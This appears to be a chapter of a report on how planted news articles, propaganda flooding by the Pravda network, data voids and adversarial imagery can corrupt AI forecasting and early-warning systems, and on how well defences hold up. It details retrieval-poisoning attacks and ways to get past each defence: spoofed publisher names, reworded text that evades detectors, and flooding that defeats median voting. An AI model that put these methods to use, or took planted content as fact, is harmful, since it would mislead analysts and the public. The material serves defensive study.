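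If warning models behave like this, an analyst could receive a confident alarm or a confident all-clear when the model should have reported that its sources conflict. The adversary can't choose which, so the method is more useful to a state that wants to discredit a warning system than to one that needs to hide a particular attack. It also leaves evidence, because anyone who reads the model's explanation will usually see that the sources disagree.

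### Why average accuracy hides the harm

Checking a system's record would not reveal the attack on stock forecasts either. The single-search forecasters predicted the right direction 48% of the time without false articles and 52% with them, a difference chance could easily explain. Accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the false article pointed the wrong way and rose from 46% to 86% when it pointed the right way. Zhang and Stadie's attacker guessed the direction and was right about half the time, so the two effects cancelled out.

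A state planning a surprise attack knows what it intends to do and can make every planted article point the wrong way, so the 15% figure is the closer guide to what its target should expect. The damage would still barely change the system's average score. Suppose a system answers 100 questions about possible attacks, and only one of the attacks is real. If reassuring planted articles cut the forecast for that attack from 70% to 10%, its Brier score rises from 0.09 to 0.81, but the average over all 100 questions rises by only 0.0072.

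The effect was stronger for short-range forecasts. On a separate set of ForecastBench stock questions, placing one article in the model's context reversed 72% of the single-search forecasts that disagreed with it when they looked seven days ahead, and 54% when they looked 30 days ahead. People also have the least time to check short-range forecasts before acting on them.

### From forecasting questions to operational warning

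The 90% figure for finding the article may be too high for the real systems. Zhang and Stadie's versions of the AIA Forecaster and the Grok system searched frozen archives of about 3,000 to 4,500 short passages rather than the live web. These versions also left out the companies' own search tools and rankings, which might push an unknown website far down the search results. Testing the real systems would have meant planting false financial news in public, which Zhang and Stadie reasonably refused to do.

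A large archive doesn't protect a system by itself, though. Lu and Zhang's archive contained 17.4 million articles, and their search still found the planted ones 84% of the time. But they added those articles directly to their own copy of the archive. A real attacker has to publish an article and wait for a crawler or news service to collect it, and some will never be collected.

False stories can get into trusted channels. Zhang and Stadie cite a fake 2021 press release announcing that Walmart would work with the cryptocurrency Litecoin. It went out through a commercial news-release service, and Litecoin's price rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story.

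The experiments used a frozen archive, where nobody can contradict an invented fine or border clash. In reality, a government would usually deny such a story within hours, and other outlets would fail to confirm it. A longer-range forecast could take this into account, but a commander with 20 minutes to respond could not wait for it.

Warning agencies also have information that these forecasters lacked, such as satellite images and intercepted messages. The simulated attackers knew exactly what the system would be asked, whereas agencies usually keep their questions secret. That secrecy is fairly weak protection, because any government can guess that its neighbour is asking whether it will attack.

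The results are also weak evidence about very unlikely events. For most of the prediction-market questions, Zhang and Stadie required a market price between 5% and 95%, which would exclude many surprise attacks. Both studies also counted most of their successes by whether a forecast crossed 50%, and an alarm threshold may be far from that. With the 80% threshold in the railhead example, causing a false alarm is often harder than pushing a forecast across 50%, but causing a missed warning can be easier. Five of Lu and Zhang's articles arguing for "no" lowered one forecaster's probabilities by an average of about 10 percentage points, enough to take a forecast of 85% below the threshold.

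Fabricated news may work best when it is about places that get little coverage. For Zhang and Stadie's questions about whether a price would be above a certain level, the single search returned the planted article only 5% of the time, because many genuine price reports ranked above it. Heavy coverage of a war should offer similar protection. But early warning is often about places that few reporters cover, where a planted story about a routine exercise might be the only news the search returns.

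## Defences against fabricated news and what they cost

Lu and Zhang measured their attacks without defences and then repeated them with defences switched on, as did Zhang and Stadie. Together, the two teams tested four defences: a list of approved publishers, a detector of machine-written text, a model that screens each article, and taking the median of separate forecasts. Each defence stopped at least one version of the attack, but attackers could get around each one with little effort. The drawbacks of a defence matter as much as its protection, because a warning system that discards genuine news will miss real threats.

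### Approved publishers

Lu and Zhang's list admitted only the 2,000 publishers that appear most often in their archive, out of about 10,600. They then attacked again with five false articles per question. When the articles came from obscure sites, the list removed them, and 14% of eligible forecasts flipped, about as many as with no attack. Ordinary forecasts were as accurate with the list as without it. But whoever supplies a page to a crawled archive can enter any publisher's name. When Lu and Zhang put approved names on the same articles, 77% of forecasts flipped, compared with 74% without the list.

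A filter that checks web addresses against a list is harder to fool. OpenAI's search tool for developers can restrict a model to up to 100 chosen domains, but it applies no filter by default.

Approved sites can still publish false stories. On 31 May 2024 the website of Poland's state news agency, the Polish Press Agency (PAP), carried a false report that Poland would call up 200,000 people and send them to Ukraine. According to Notes from Poland (2024), the story appeared at 2 p.m., the agency withdrew it, and it appeared again at 2.20. Senior officials blamed Russian hackers, and PAP reported that prosecutors were investigating possible links to foreign intelligence. Any sensible list of Polish sources would include PAP, and a mobilisation is the kind of news a warning system looks for. Official databases can also carry false information. Zhang and Stadie cite a 2015 case in which someone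 filed a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon in the US securities regulator's system, and Avon's shares rose 20%.

A publisher list also removes small outlets, such as a local news site that may be first to report a convoy. Lu and Zhang's questions came from prediction platforms, which favour topics large outlets cover anyway, so their test probably understates this drawback.

### Detecting machine-written text

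Language models tend to produce likely words, so their text usually has low perplexity, the measure of unpredictability used earlier for hidden triggers. In Lu and Zhang's archive, the false articles had a median perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for genuine news. A threshold that discarded 5% of the genuine news removed every false article, or 92% of them when a different model calculated the perplexity.

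A small change in how the attacker's model wrote the articles undid most of the filter's benefit. The filter then caught only 31% of them, and the rest still flipped 67% of eligible forecasts. Zhang and Stadie's articles were harder to detect from the start. When Zhang and Stadie ran a detector on their 230 draft articles for prediction-market questions, 226 scored within the normal range for genuine news.

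Other research also suggests that detectors are unreliable. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites a comparison in which two detectors caught 91–94% of text that came straight from a model, but only 15–31% of human text that a model had rewritten. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested commercial detectors on scientific abstracts. The detectors missed over 96% of AI-written abstracts that special software had reworked, but flagged 38–80% of human abstracts that a model had only lightly edited.

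Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not separate true news from false. About half of new English-language articles online are now mainly AI-generated, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), and many are presumably accurate. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) examined 186,000 articles from about 1,500 newspapers and found that 9% were partly or wholly machine-written. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000, 9.3% at smaller ones, and 31% among articles in languages other than English. Both sources rely on detectors, which work better when nobody is trying to evade them. A filter for machine-written text would remove a larger share of articles from the local and foreign-language press, which an early-warning system most needs. It would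 also let through false stories written by people.

### A model that screens the articles

Zhang and Stadie's next defence uses a language model to check each retrieved passage for fabrication and deletes any it flags. Microsoft and NVIDIA already sell tools that screen retrieved documents in a similar way, but those tools check for planted instructions, sensitive data or irrelevant text.

As noted earlier, the models flagged on average 98% of fabricated passages and 46% of genuine ones, but individual models differed widely. GLM-5.3 Flash, the most lenient, flagged 20% of genuine passages and missed 8% of fabricated ones. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every fabricated passage but also 68% of genuine ones.

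At these rates, a flag is weak evidence that a passage is false, because it multiplies the odds by only 98/46, or about 2.1. If one passage in 1,000 is false, the models flag that one and about 460 genuine ones, so 99.8% of what the filter deletes is real news.

A filter using three of the models weakened the basic attack, cutting the reversal rate for one invented article from 74% to 23%. But it also deleted 47% of the genuine new articles Zhang and Stadie had set aside as a control. Of the forecasts large enough to act on without the filter, only 37% were still large enough and on the same side with it.

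Chatbots have also dismissed genuine news as false. After the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Wired asked several chatbots about it. Some gave wildly inaccurate answers, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, blamed the confusion on things like sensational headlines and misinformation. Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly. A warning system that dismissed the seizure of a head of state would fail at its main job.

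An attacker can get past the filter by altering genuine articles instead of inventing new ones. The filter removed only 35% of altered articles, and altered articles reversed 32% of opposing forecasts with or without it. An invented article reversed 74% when the system had no defence, so the filter still limits what a well-informed attacker can do.

The models were much better at comparing passages than at judging them one at a time. When Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of five passages was false, the models identified it 94% of the time. A system might use this ability by setting aside the most suspicious passage and checking how much the forecast changes. Neither study tested this approach, and a real system doesn't know how many of its passages are false.

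### Separate forecasts and their median

Another defence is to limit the influence of each false article that gets through. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, developed this idea for question answering. Their system splits the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers, so no single passage can influence them all. On one set of news questions, it answered 71% correctly without an attack. They also proved that it would answer at least 38% correctly if an attacker planted a few passages, however those were worded.

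Forecasts are easier to combine than sentences, because a system can take the median. Suppose seven separate forecasts put the chance of an attack at 10%, 12%, 15%, 18%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The median is 18%. If an adversary raises the lowest forecast to 95%, the median rises only to 20%, while the average rises from 19% to 31%.

If an adversary changes the lowest three forecasts to 95%, the list becomes 18%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 95%, 95%, 95%, and the median rises only to 30%, the highest honest forecast. If the adversary corrupts a fourth forecast, the list becomes 20%, 25%, 30%, 95%, 95%, 95%, 95%, and the adversary alone determines the median, which is now 95%.

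An even number of forecasts gives slightly less protection, because the median is the average of the middle two. If four of eight forecasts are at 95% and the highest honest forecast is 30%, the median is 62.5%, which is above 50% but below the 80% alert threshold in the railhead example.

Lu and Zhang had their system make one forecast from each article, plus one with no article, and take the median. With this defence, a single false article flipped 18% of eligible forecasts, down from 56%, and they attribute the remaining flips to random variation. The defence also improved ordinary forecasts, cutting the average Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, because their small models had been raising their forecasts whenever they read more articles. Five false articles still flipped 52% of eligible forecasts, down from 74%, since five of the roughly seven forecasts in the median then came from false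 articles.

Flooding works because the search returns only a limited number of articles, those that best match the question. If it returns seven, an adversary needs to have written four of them to win the vote. Writing four articles instead of one takes almost no effort, while the defender cannot obtain more genuine reporting about a border where little is happening.

Zhang and Stadie therefore applied the limit before the search. They divided the archive at random into eight parts, had each of eight runs search only one part, and took the median. A false passage can reach only one run, however well it matches the question. In the test most favourable to this defence, the reversal rate fell from 82% to 14%.

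Extra articles defeat this method too, because they land in different parts. If an attacker adds *m* articles and each falls at random into one of eight parts, the expected number of parts containing at least one is

8 × (1 − (7/8)^*m*)

This gives 1 part for one article, 3.3 for four and 7.1 for sixteen. In the experiment, four reports describing the same invented event from different angles reached 36% of the runs, or about three in eight. The reversal rate rose from 15% to 38%, no better than the 33% when all eight runs searched the whole archive.

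The median also discounts a lone true report in the same way as a lone false one, which is particularly bad for a warning system. If a single local paper reports tanks on a night train, the run that finds the story may raise its forecast sharply, but the other seven runs largely determine the median. Zhang and Stadie found that splitting the archive cut the response to a genuine new article by about a third.

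### Both defences together

Screening removes invented articles regardless of number, and taking the median forecast can cancel the effect of a few altered ones. Zhang and Stadie combined the two defences by having each of the eight runs screen its own five passages before forecasting. The table shows the reversal rates. Repeating the forecasts with no planted articles reversed 9% of them.

| Planted articles | Median only | Median and screening |
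| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 invented | 15% | 11% |
| 4 invented, from different angles | 38% | 11% |
| 4 altered genuine articles | 17% | 7% |
| 8 altered genuine articles | 18% | 14% |
| 16 altered genuine articles | 26% | 18% |

The combination held against four articles of either kind but failed against sixteen. Zhang and Stadie had decided before the test that it would fail if the reversal rate rose at least 10 points above its level with four altered articles, and by more than chance would easily explain. The rate rose 11 points. This was a mild failure, since only 18% of the opposing forecasts reversed, and with 42 questions that is not clearly different from the 9% that reversed without an attack. But on 38% of the questions, the screening now missed an altered article in most of the eight runs. Zhang and Stadie did not test more than sixteen articles, and a state could easily publish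 hundreds.

With no attack, the combined defence changed 29% of decisions. Rerunning the undefended system changed 9%, so roughly 20 percentage points are due to the defence. Splitting the archive without screening changed 25% of decisions, so the split caused most of the defence's effect. The screening discarded 39% of the genuine passages. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%, which in a warning system would mean fewer false alarms and more missed warnings.

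Each forecast also took 48 model calls, 40 for screening and 8 for forecasting, compared with one in the simplest system. This is affordable, since a single-search forecast cost about a third of a cent.

Zhang and Stadie found no clear loss of accuracy when they used either defence alone. This is weak reassurance, because the undefended system predicted share prices no better than chance.

### Systems that search the open web

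The AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system have no archive of their own to split among their agents. They send queries to a search service that returns the best matches from its whole index, and they can't limit a search to a random eighth of the web. Every agent therefore searches the same index, and one well-matched article can reach most of them. Dividing up the results afterwards is a weaker defence, because planted articles may already fill most of the list, as they did in Lu and Zhang's test. Of the two defences Zhang and Stadie tested, these systems can use only the screening.

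*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence for web search that works from the search results alone. A model answers the question separately from each result, and a second model marks which pairs of answers contradict each other. The system then keeps the largest set of results whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked results if there is a tie, and answers the question from that set.

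With GPT-4o-mini and ten results, this system correctly answered 76% of one set of news questions when there was no attack, and 70% when an attacker controlled the top result. Without the defence, the same attack cut accuracy from 77% to 49%. The attack used planted instructions, but Shen and colleagues report a similar pattern for planted false facts. Their mathematical guarantee assumes the attacker controls at most a fifth of the results, or two out of ten. A later method, *PRA-RAG* (2026), compares many small subsets of the results and also relies on most of them being clean.

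These methods will probably work less well for forecasting. Shen and colleagues tested their system on questions with settled answers, which are likely to appear on several web pages. Few genuine articles say whether an army will cross a border next month. The system drops results that don't help to answer the question, so it might discard the genuine articles and keep the planted one. If most articles say the border is calm, it might discard the first true report of an invasion.

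A developer could also give each agent its own list of websites, using a domain filter like OpenAI's. An attacker would then need to place a false story on sites from several lists. Zhang and Stadie mention isolating agents by source but did not test it.

### Signatures, corroboration and human forecasts

Lu and Zhang also call for signed news feeds, in which a publisher attaches a digital signature to each article. A signature would stop an attacker from putting a trusted publisher's name on text it didn't write, the trick that defeated their publisher list. Neither study tested signed feeds. Signatures would not have solved the problem at PAP if the agency's system had automatically signed whatever appeared on its service. They could still help correct forecasts afterwards if publishers also signed their withdrawals and the warning system reran every forecast that had used the withdrawn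 story.

Requiring independent corroboration is more promising against a flood of articles. Zhang and Stadie suggest treating near-identical reports as one source and requiring several sources before a claim counts. Sixteen versions of one story would then count as one report. But software has to work out which reports are independent, and different publishers' names don't prove that they are. Russell and colleagues note that Advance Publications, which owns many US news sites, often runs the same article on several of them. Four invented reports from different angles would be even harder to recognise as one source. The rule would also delay a warning until a second source had confirmed the first report. Nobody has measured how much genuine news it would suppress.

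A system could also compare its forecasts with those of people. In Lu and Zhang's test, prediction-market prices had an average Brier score of 0.074, far better than the 0.184 of their best AI forecaster. On the Tether question, market prices implied a 9% chance, and the attack widened the gap between the market and the AI's forecast from 6 percentage points to 86. Market prices implied a 1% chance that China would lift its ban on Bitcoin by 30 June, while false articles raised the AI's forecast from 15% to 85%. An alert for gaps of more than 50 points would have caught both attacks. But these are selected examples, and Lu and Zhang did not test such an alert or count how often it would go off without an attack.

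A large gap between the AI's forecast and the market price should prompt someone to check the evidence, but it shouldn't automatically overrule the AI, which may have found real news before traders did. Many warning questions have no market, and an agency that opened one would reveal what it was worried about. Traders can also fall for the same false story, as they did with the fake Walmart announcement about Litecoin.

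Betting markets also give people a reason to corrupt the news. In November 2025 someone made an unauthorised edit to the map of the war in Ukraine published by the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank. ISW (2025) acknowledged the edit and said it had removed the change before the next day's work began. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the edit showed a false Russian advance on the city of Myrnohrad, just as a bet on its capture was being settled. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, Fabian (2026), a military correspondent, describes how gamblers threatened to kill him in March 2026 unless he rewrote a report of an Iranian missile impact in Israel. A private panel of forecasters with no money at stake would avoid that incentive, but it would be slower than a market and would still read much of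 the same news.

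## The Pravda network and the flooding of the web

The researchers who tested false articles on AI forecasters used closed archives whose contents they chose. The Pravda network publishes propaganda in bulk on the open web, where search engines and AI developers may collect it. "Pravda" is Russian for "truth", and the network is separate from the older Russian site Pravda.ru.

### Millions of articles, few readers

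The network started in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign disinformation, identified it in February 2024 and traced its administration to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

By early 2025 the network had 150 sites aimed at 49 countries, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. About 40 of the sites were in Russian and targeted Ukrainian cities and regions. About 70 targeted Europe, about 30 targeted countries elsewhere, from Burkina Faso to Japan, and the rest covered themes such as NATO or Donald Trump. The sites publish in dozens of languages, copying from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and do no reporting of their own.

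The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or about 3.6 million a year. Hardly anyone reads them. One of its English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers.

The American Sunlight Project therefore suspected that the operators were writing for machines, a tactic it named "LLM grooming". John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, described a similar plan at a meeting there in January 2025, saying that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

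Leaked documents from a different Russian operation are better evidence of intent. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 documents from the Social Design Agency, a contractor under US, British and EU sanctions. The agency planned Wikipedia-style sites, including about 200,000 pages for Germany, to influence search engines and chatbots. It built at least three such sites for Armenia before the hosting company blocked them.

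None of this proves what the Pravda network's operators want. Automated copying costs very little, and Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, as Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). A contractor might also publish millions of unread articles just to show its funders impressive numbers.

### Training data and live search

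The network's text could reach a chatbot's answers through the model's training data or through a live web search.

Many developers, especially outside the leading labs, train on Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found only 37 articles from the network's English-language site in the archive in November 2024 and, a year later, about 40,000. That is still only 0.002% of one of Common Crawl's monthly releases, which each hold about 2 billion pages.

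DFRLab could not test whether models had learned from these articles, because the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B Base, was trained on text from before 2024 and most of the articles are newer. Instead, DFRLab tested older propaganda by giving the model an article's opening sentence and checking whether it continued the article word for word. The model reproduced almost all of a 2023 RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from another Russian propaganda site, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Many pages from Glassbridge, a group of pro-China sites, could not have had any effect because the archive had saved them without their text. The pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software does not run.

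This test detects only memorised wording. A model might pick up a false claim without memorising any article, or memorise an article and still answer correctly. In the 250-document study, which DFRLab cites as a reason for concern, models learned to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A false claim about Ukraine, by contrast, has to compete with all the other text about the war in the training data.

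Live search is easier to study because chatbots usually cite the pages they use. Viginum found that the network uses search engine optimisation to make its pages rank higher in search results.

### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as a user trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. One false claim was that Ukraine's president had banned Trump's social network, Truth Social. When NewsGuard asked why he had banned it, six of the ten chatbots answered as if the ban were real.

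NewsGuard exaggerated considerably when it wrote that the network's 3.6 million articles were "now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". The chatbots linked to the network's false stories in 56 answers, or 12%, and cited 92 different articles. Some of the other answers that repeated the false stories may have drawn on the Russian outlets that the network copies.

In April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in each country. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited the network. Only four used a link to the network to support a false claim.

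NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it urged caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. NewsGuard also wrote a third of its questions as if the user wanted misinformation, and it tested more chatbots, including some minor ones. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions, which makes the difference between the two audits' results hard to investigate.

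Both audits also covered very few claims. If every chatbot had failed on one more of the 13 questions, the 5% figure would have been about 13%. Neither audit's figure is a good estimate of how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda in general.

The wording of a question also affects which sources chatbots cite. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, asked four chatbots about the war in five languages. Russian state-linked sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% when the user demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two links in the 300 answers led to the Pravda network.

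### The shortage of other sources

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to a shortage of other sources. When reliable outlets have published little or nothing about a subject (a "data void"), a chatbot's search returns whatever exists. All 34 answers that cited the network answered narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. None answered the three questions about widely debunked claims.

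A chatbot can also find little on a subject even when newspapers have covered it well. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the US think tank FDD, notes that the best newspapers usually charge for access or block AI companies' crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar are free to read.

The shortage of sources doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation. Alyukov and colleagues argue that operators who wanted to exploit gaps in coverage would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas this network copies pro-Kremlin material of every kind. That argument is weak, because a network that publishes 3.6 million articles a year in dozens of languages will fill many gaps without targeting them.

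Guerra, Jobe and colleagues tested the explanation in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026). They invented 56 harmless false claims, such as one about the colour of small aircraft at an air show, and published a single web page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers. Of the answers that used its content, 73% gave no warning about it.

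Whether a page appeared in answers depended mostly on its website. Pages on an old, established site or on a new site that the researchers had submitted to Google appeared in 42% of answers, while pages on new sites they had not submitted never appeared. Writing the page in a style that AI search tools supposedly prefer had no detectable effect.

This shows that one page can be enough to get a claim into an answer when almost nothing else exists on the subject. It is unclear how much the lack of other sources contributes, because Guerra and colleagues tested only one claim on a well-covered subject. They attached that claim to the heavily reported Epstein files, and it appeared in one answer out of nine.

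### Audits of 2026 models

The largest audit so far is *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, December 2026). It used software to write 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine and put them to five leading models. The models sometimes cited the Pravda network but cited reliable news far more often. When they gave the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

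The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested only claims with little or no mainstream coverage. The think tank Demos tested 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group under US and EU sanctions. Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports the results, and Miller's *AI Manipulation* gives the sample size.

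| Audit | Subject of the questions | Answers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greene and Shapiro, five models | Kremlin narratives and ordinary news about Ukraine | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives, and fewer on ordinary questions |
| Demos, five models | Lurid claims from one sanctioned group | 3,000 | 17% served the group's interests, 52% rejected the claim |
| GDI, Claude Sonnet 5 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 128 | 70% repeated the claim, about 20% as fact |
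| GDI, Mistral Large | The same claims | 128 | 71% repeated the claim, about 34% as fact |

The shortage of sources is probably the main reason GDI's rates are so much higher. GDI also counted answers that repeated a claim and then cast doubt on it, so the share of answers that presented a claim as fact is the fairer comparison with Greene and Shapiro. That share is still two to three times their upper limit.

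The Demos figures are weaker evidence about current chatbots, because OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that the model Demos tested had been retired and was never the one in the public ChatGPT. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR ran a smaller test with 30 questions about recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but some of the AI summaries at the top of search results warranted more caution.

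An average over thousands of questions about the war in Ukraine, one of the most heavily reported in history, is reassuring for ordinary users. But a warning agency that watches places with little news coverage should pay more attention to GDI's figures.

### A village that had not fallen

One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. It had not, but Russia's defence ministry said it had, and Russian state media repeated the claim. Mistral answered without a caveat that Russia had taken the village "as of August 2026". Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation.

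GDI asked Mistral the same question eight times. Its answers ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to presenting it as fact. If a warning system asks only once and turns the answer into an alert, whether it raises a false alarm may depend on chance.

In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, false claims about a recent event were the most likely to appear, with odds about 3.6 times the average for all types of claim. The experiment included only about ten such claims, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 8. A likely reason is that reliable outlets have not yet published much about a sudden event, and search engines favour new pages.

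An attacker who sets up a website on the day of a crisis may be too late, however. Google took up to two days to index the planted pages, and AI companies' crawlers took about ten days to find those on the established site. The Pravda network already has sites that crawlers visit regularly. Its years of unread articles may be useful to its operators mainly because they keep those sites ready for a crisis that nobody else has written about yet.

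Suppose an explosion at 3 a.m. closes the railhead from the earlier example and cuts off the local phone network. A hostile ministry blames saboteurs from across the border, and within an hour 12 sites have published its statement in 12 languages. The warning system's search might return all 12 copies and no other reports of the explosion.

### False corroboration, lost time and true reports dismissed

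Open-source intelligence is drawn from public material such as news, social media posts and commercial satellite images. Analysts who use it rely heavily on corroboration, but copied or synthetic content can make a single claim appear to come from several independent sources.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that a border village has fallen, and a report of its capture is five times as likely if the village has fallen as if it has not. One report raises the probability to about 5%. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 and raise the probability to 56%. If the second and third reports copy the first, the probability should stay at about 5%.

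Software can recognise word-for-word copies, but translations and AI paraphrases are harder to match. AI systems can also add to the apparent agreement among sources. Lawfare describes how a false story spreads through fringe outlets until AI systems reinforce it by summarising it. An analyst who then finds the story in a chatbot's answer might count the chatbot as another source.

Checking all this takes time. Reading every article in the Pravda network for one minute each would keep seven people busy around the clock, although most of the articles are copies and don't need to be read separately. A fabricated video takes much longer to check than an article, and it may arrive when analysts are busiest. According to BISI's *AI-Driven Information Warfare*, AI-generated videos of missile strikes on Tel Aviv and downed F-35 jets spread in five languages within hours during the "Twelve-Day War"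 between Iran and Israel. Some operations deliberately waste analysts' time. Alyukov and colleagues mention Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that flooded analysts with requests to debunk false stories.

Analysts who see many fakes may also start to dismiss true reports. Claude's caution about Volnoye was right, but the same caution about a village that really had fallen could delay a warning. The attacker can exploit this by calling genuine footage fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend".

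The audits do not measure this error. NewsGuard, GDI and Alyukov and colleagues all tested chatbots on false or disputed claims, so a chatbot that denied everything would have scored very well. An audit for a warning agency should also include true events that few sources have reported and count how many the system rejects.

### Blocking, labelling and filling the gaps

The simplest remedy is to block known propaganda sites. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, which reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. But the list made no clear difference to how often Claude agreed with the false claims (10 of 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the same claims were probably available elsewhere. NewsGuard warns that the network keeps adding new domains and that its stories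 come from other outlets.

An adversary's propaganda is evidence of what the adversary is doing, which gives a warning agency another reason not to block everything. A sudden run of stories about atrocities across a border may be preparation for an invasion. The agency needs to treat these stories as claims by the hostile state and not count them as confirming one another.

Labels would help with this. Maristany de las Casas recommends that AI companies share a list of state-linked sources and label any they cite. A label works only if it affects the model's answer. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from sanctioned Russian outlets. Three provided full summaries, sometimes after finding pages about the sanctions on those outlets.

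Developers can also filter training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing propaganda sites, including the Pravda network. Filtering training data doesn't change what a model finds through live search, so it would not have helped with a claim as recent as the one about Volnoye.

Wording questions sceptically gives users only weak protection. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, it did not reliably keep planted pages out of the answers. It made warnings more common, but they still accompanied only 54% of ChatGPT's answers that used planted content, and 29% of Gemini's.

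Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines pass a warning to the chatbot when a query returns few reliable results. A warning system could similarly show analysts how many independent sources support a claim and who published it first. The first true report of an attack would trigger the same warning, so the system should respond by looking for more evidence and never by closing the alert.

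They also recommend more support for good journalism, so that fewer subjects lack reliable coverage. This would help with neglected regions and long-running disputes, but in the first hours after an explosion, accurate reports may not exist yet. During that time, an agency has to gather its own information, by telephoning someone near the railhead or ordering a satellite image.

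## Decoys, altered surfaces and false ship positions

A satellite image can confirm or refute a doubtful news report, but an adversary can change what the satellite photographs, for example with a decoy or a patterned roof.

### From pixels to a label

To a computer, a photograph is a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. An image detector passes this grid through layers of small filters. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger shapes, such as the outline of a windscreen. The detector then draws boxes around possible objects, scores how likely each box is to contain, say, a lorry, and discards boxes that score below a threshold.

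A detector learns for itself which features identify a lorry, and training favours any feature that separates lorries from everything else in the training pictures. The detector can therefore miss an object that looks unlike the training examples, even if a person would easily recognise it.

The best-known example, told by military AI researcher Paul Scharre in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, is a test of a robot with an AI detector against US Marines. The detector came from the Squad X programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Its developers had spent a week training it to identify Marines (WashU, 2023). Business Insider reports that eight Marines then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres,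 two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked up behind branches from a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight.

The Marines needed only a day and no technical knowledge to beat the detector. It had learned from people walking, and a somersaulting Marine has few of the features of a walking one. A human guard would have noticed a moving box without needing to know what was inside. The developers could add somersaults and boxes to the training data, but the next squad would think of something else. An alarm that responds to anything that moves would catch every Marine, but dogs and plastic bags would also set it off. This is an anecdote about one old detector, and a current model trained on far more pictures would probably do better.

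An attacker who knows the model's weights can design a pattern to lower its score. Near any particular picture, a detector behaves roughly like a weighted sum. If *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i*, from 0 to 1, and *w*ᵢ is that pixel's influence, the probability *p* that the detector assigns to "lorry" follows

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

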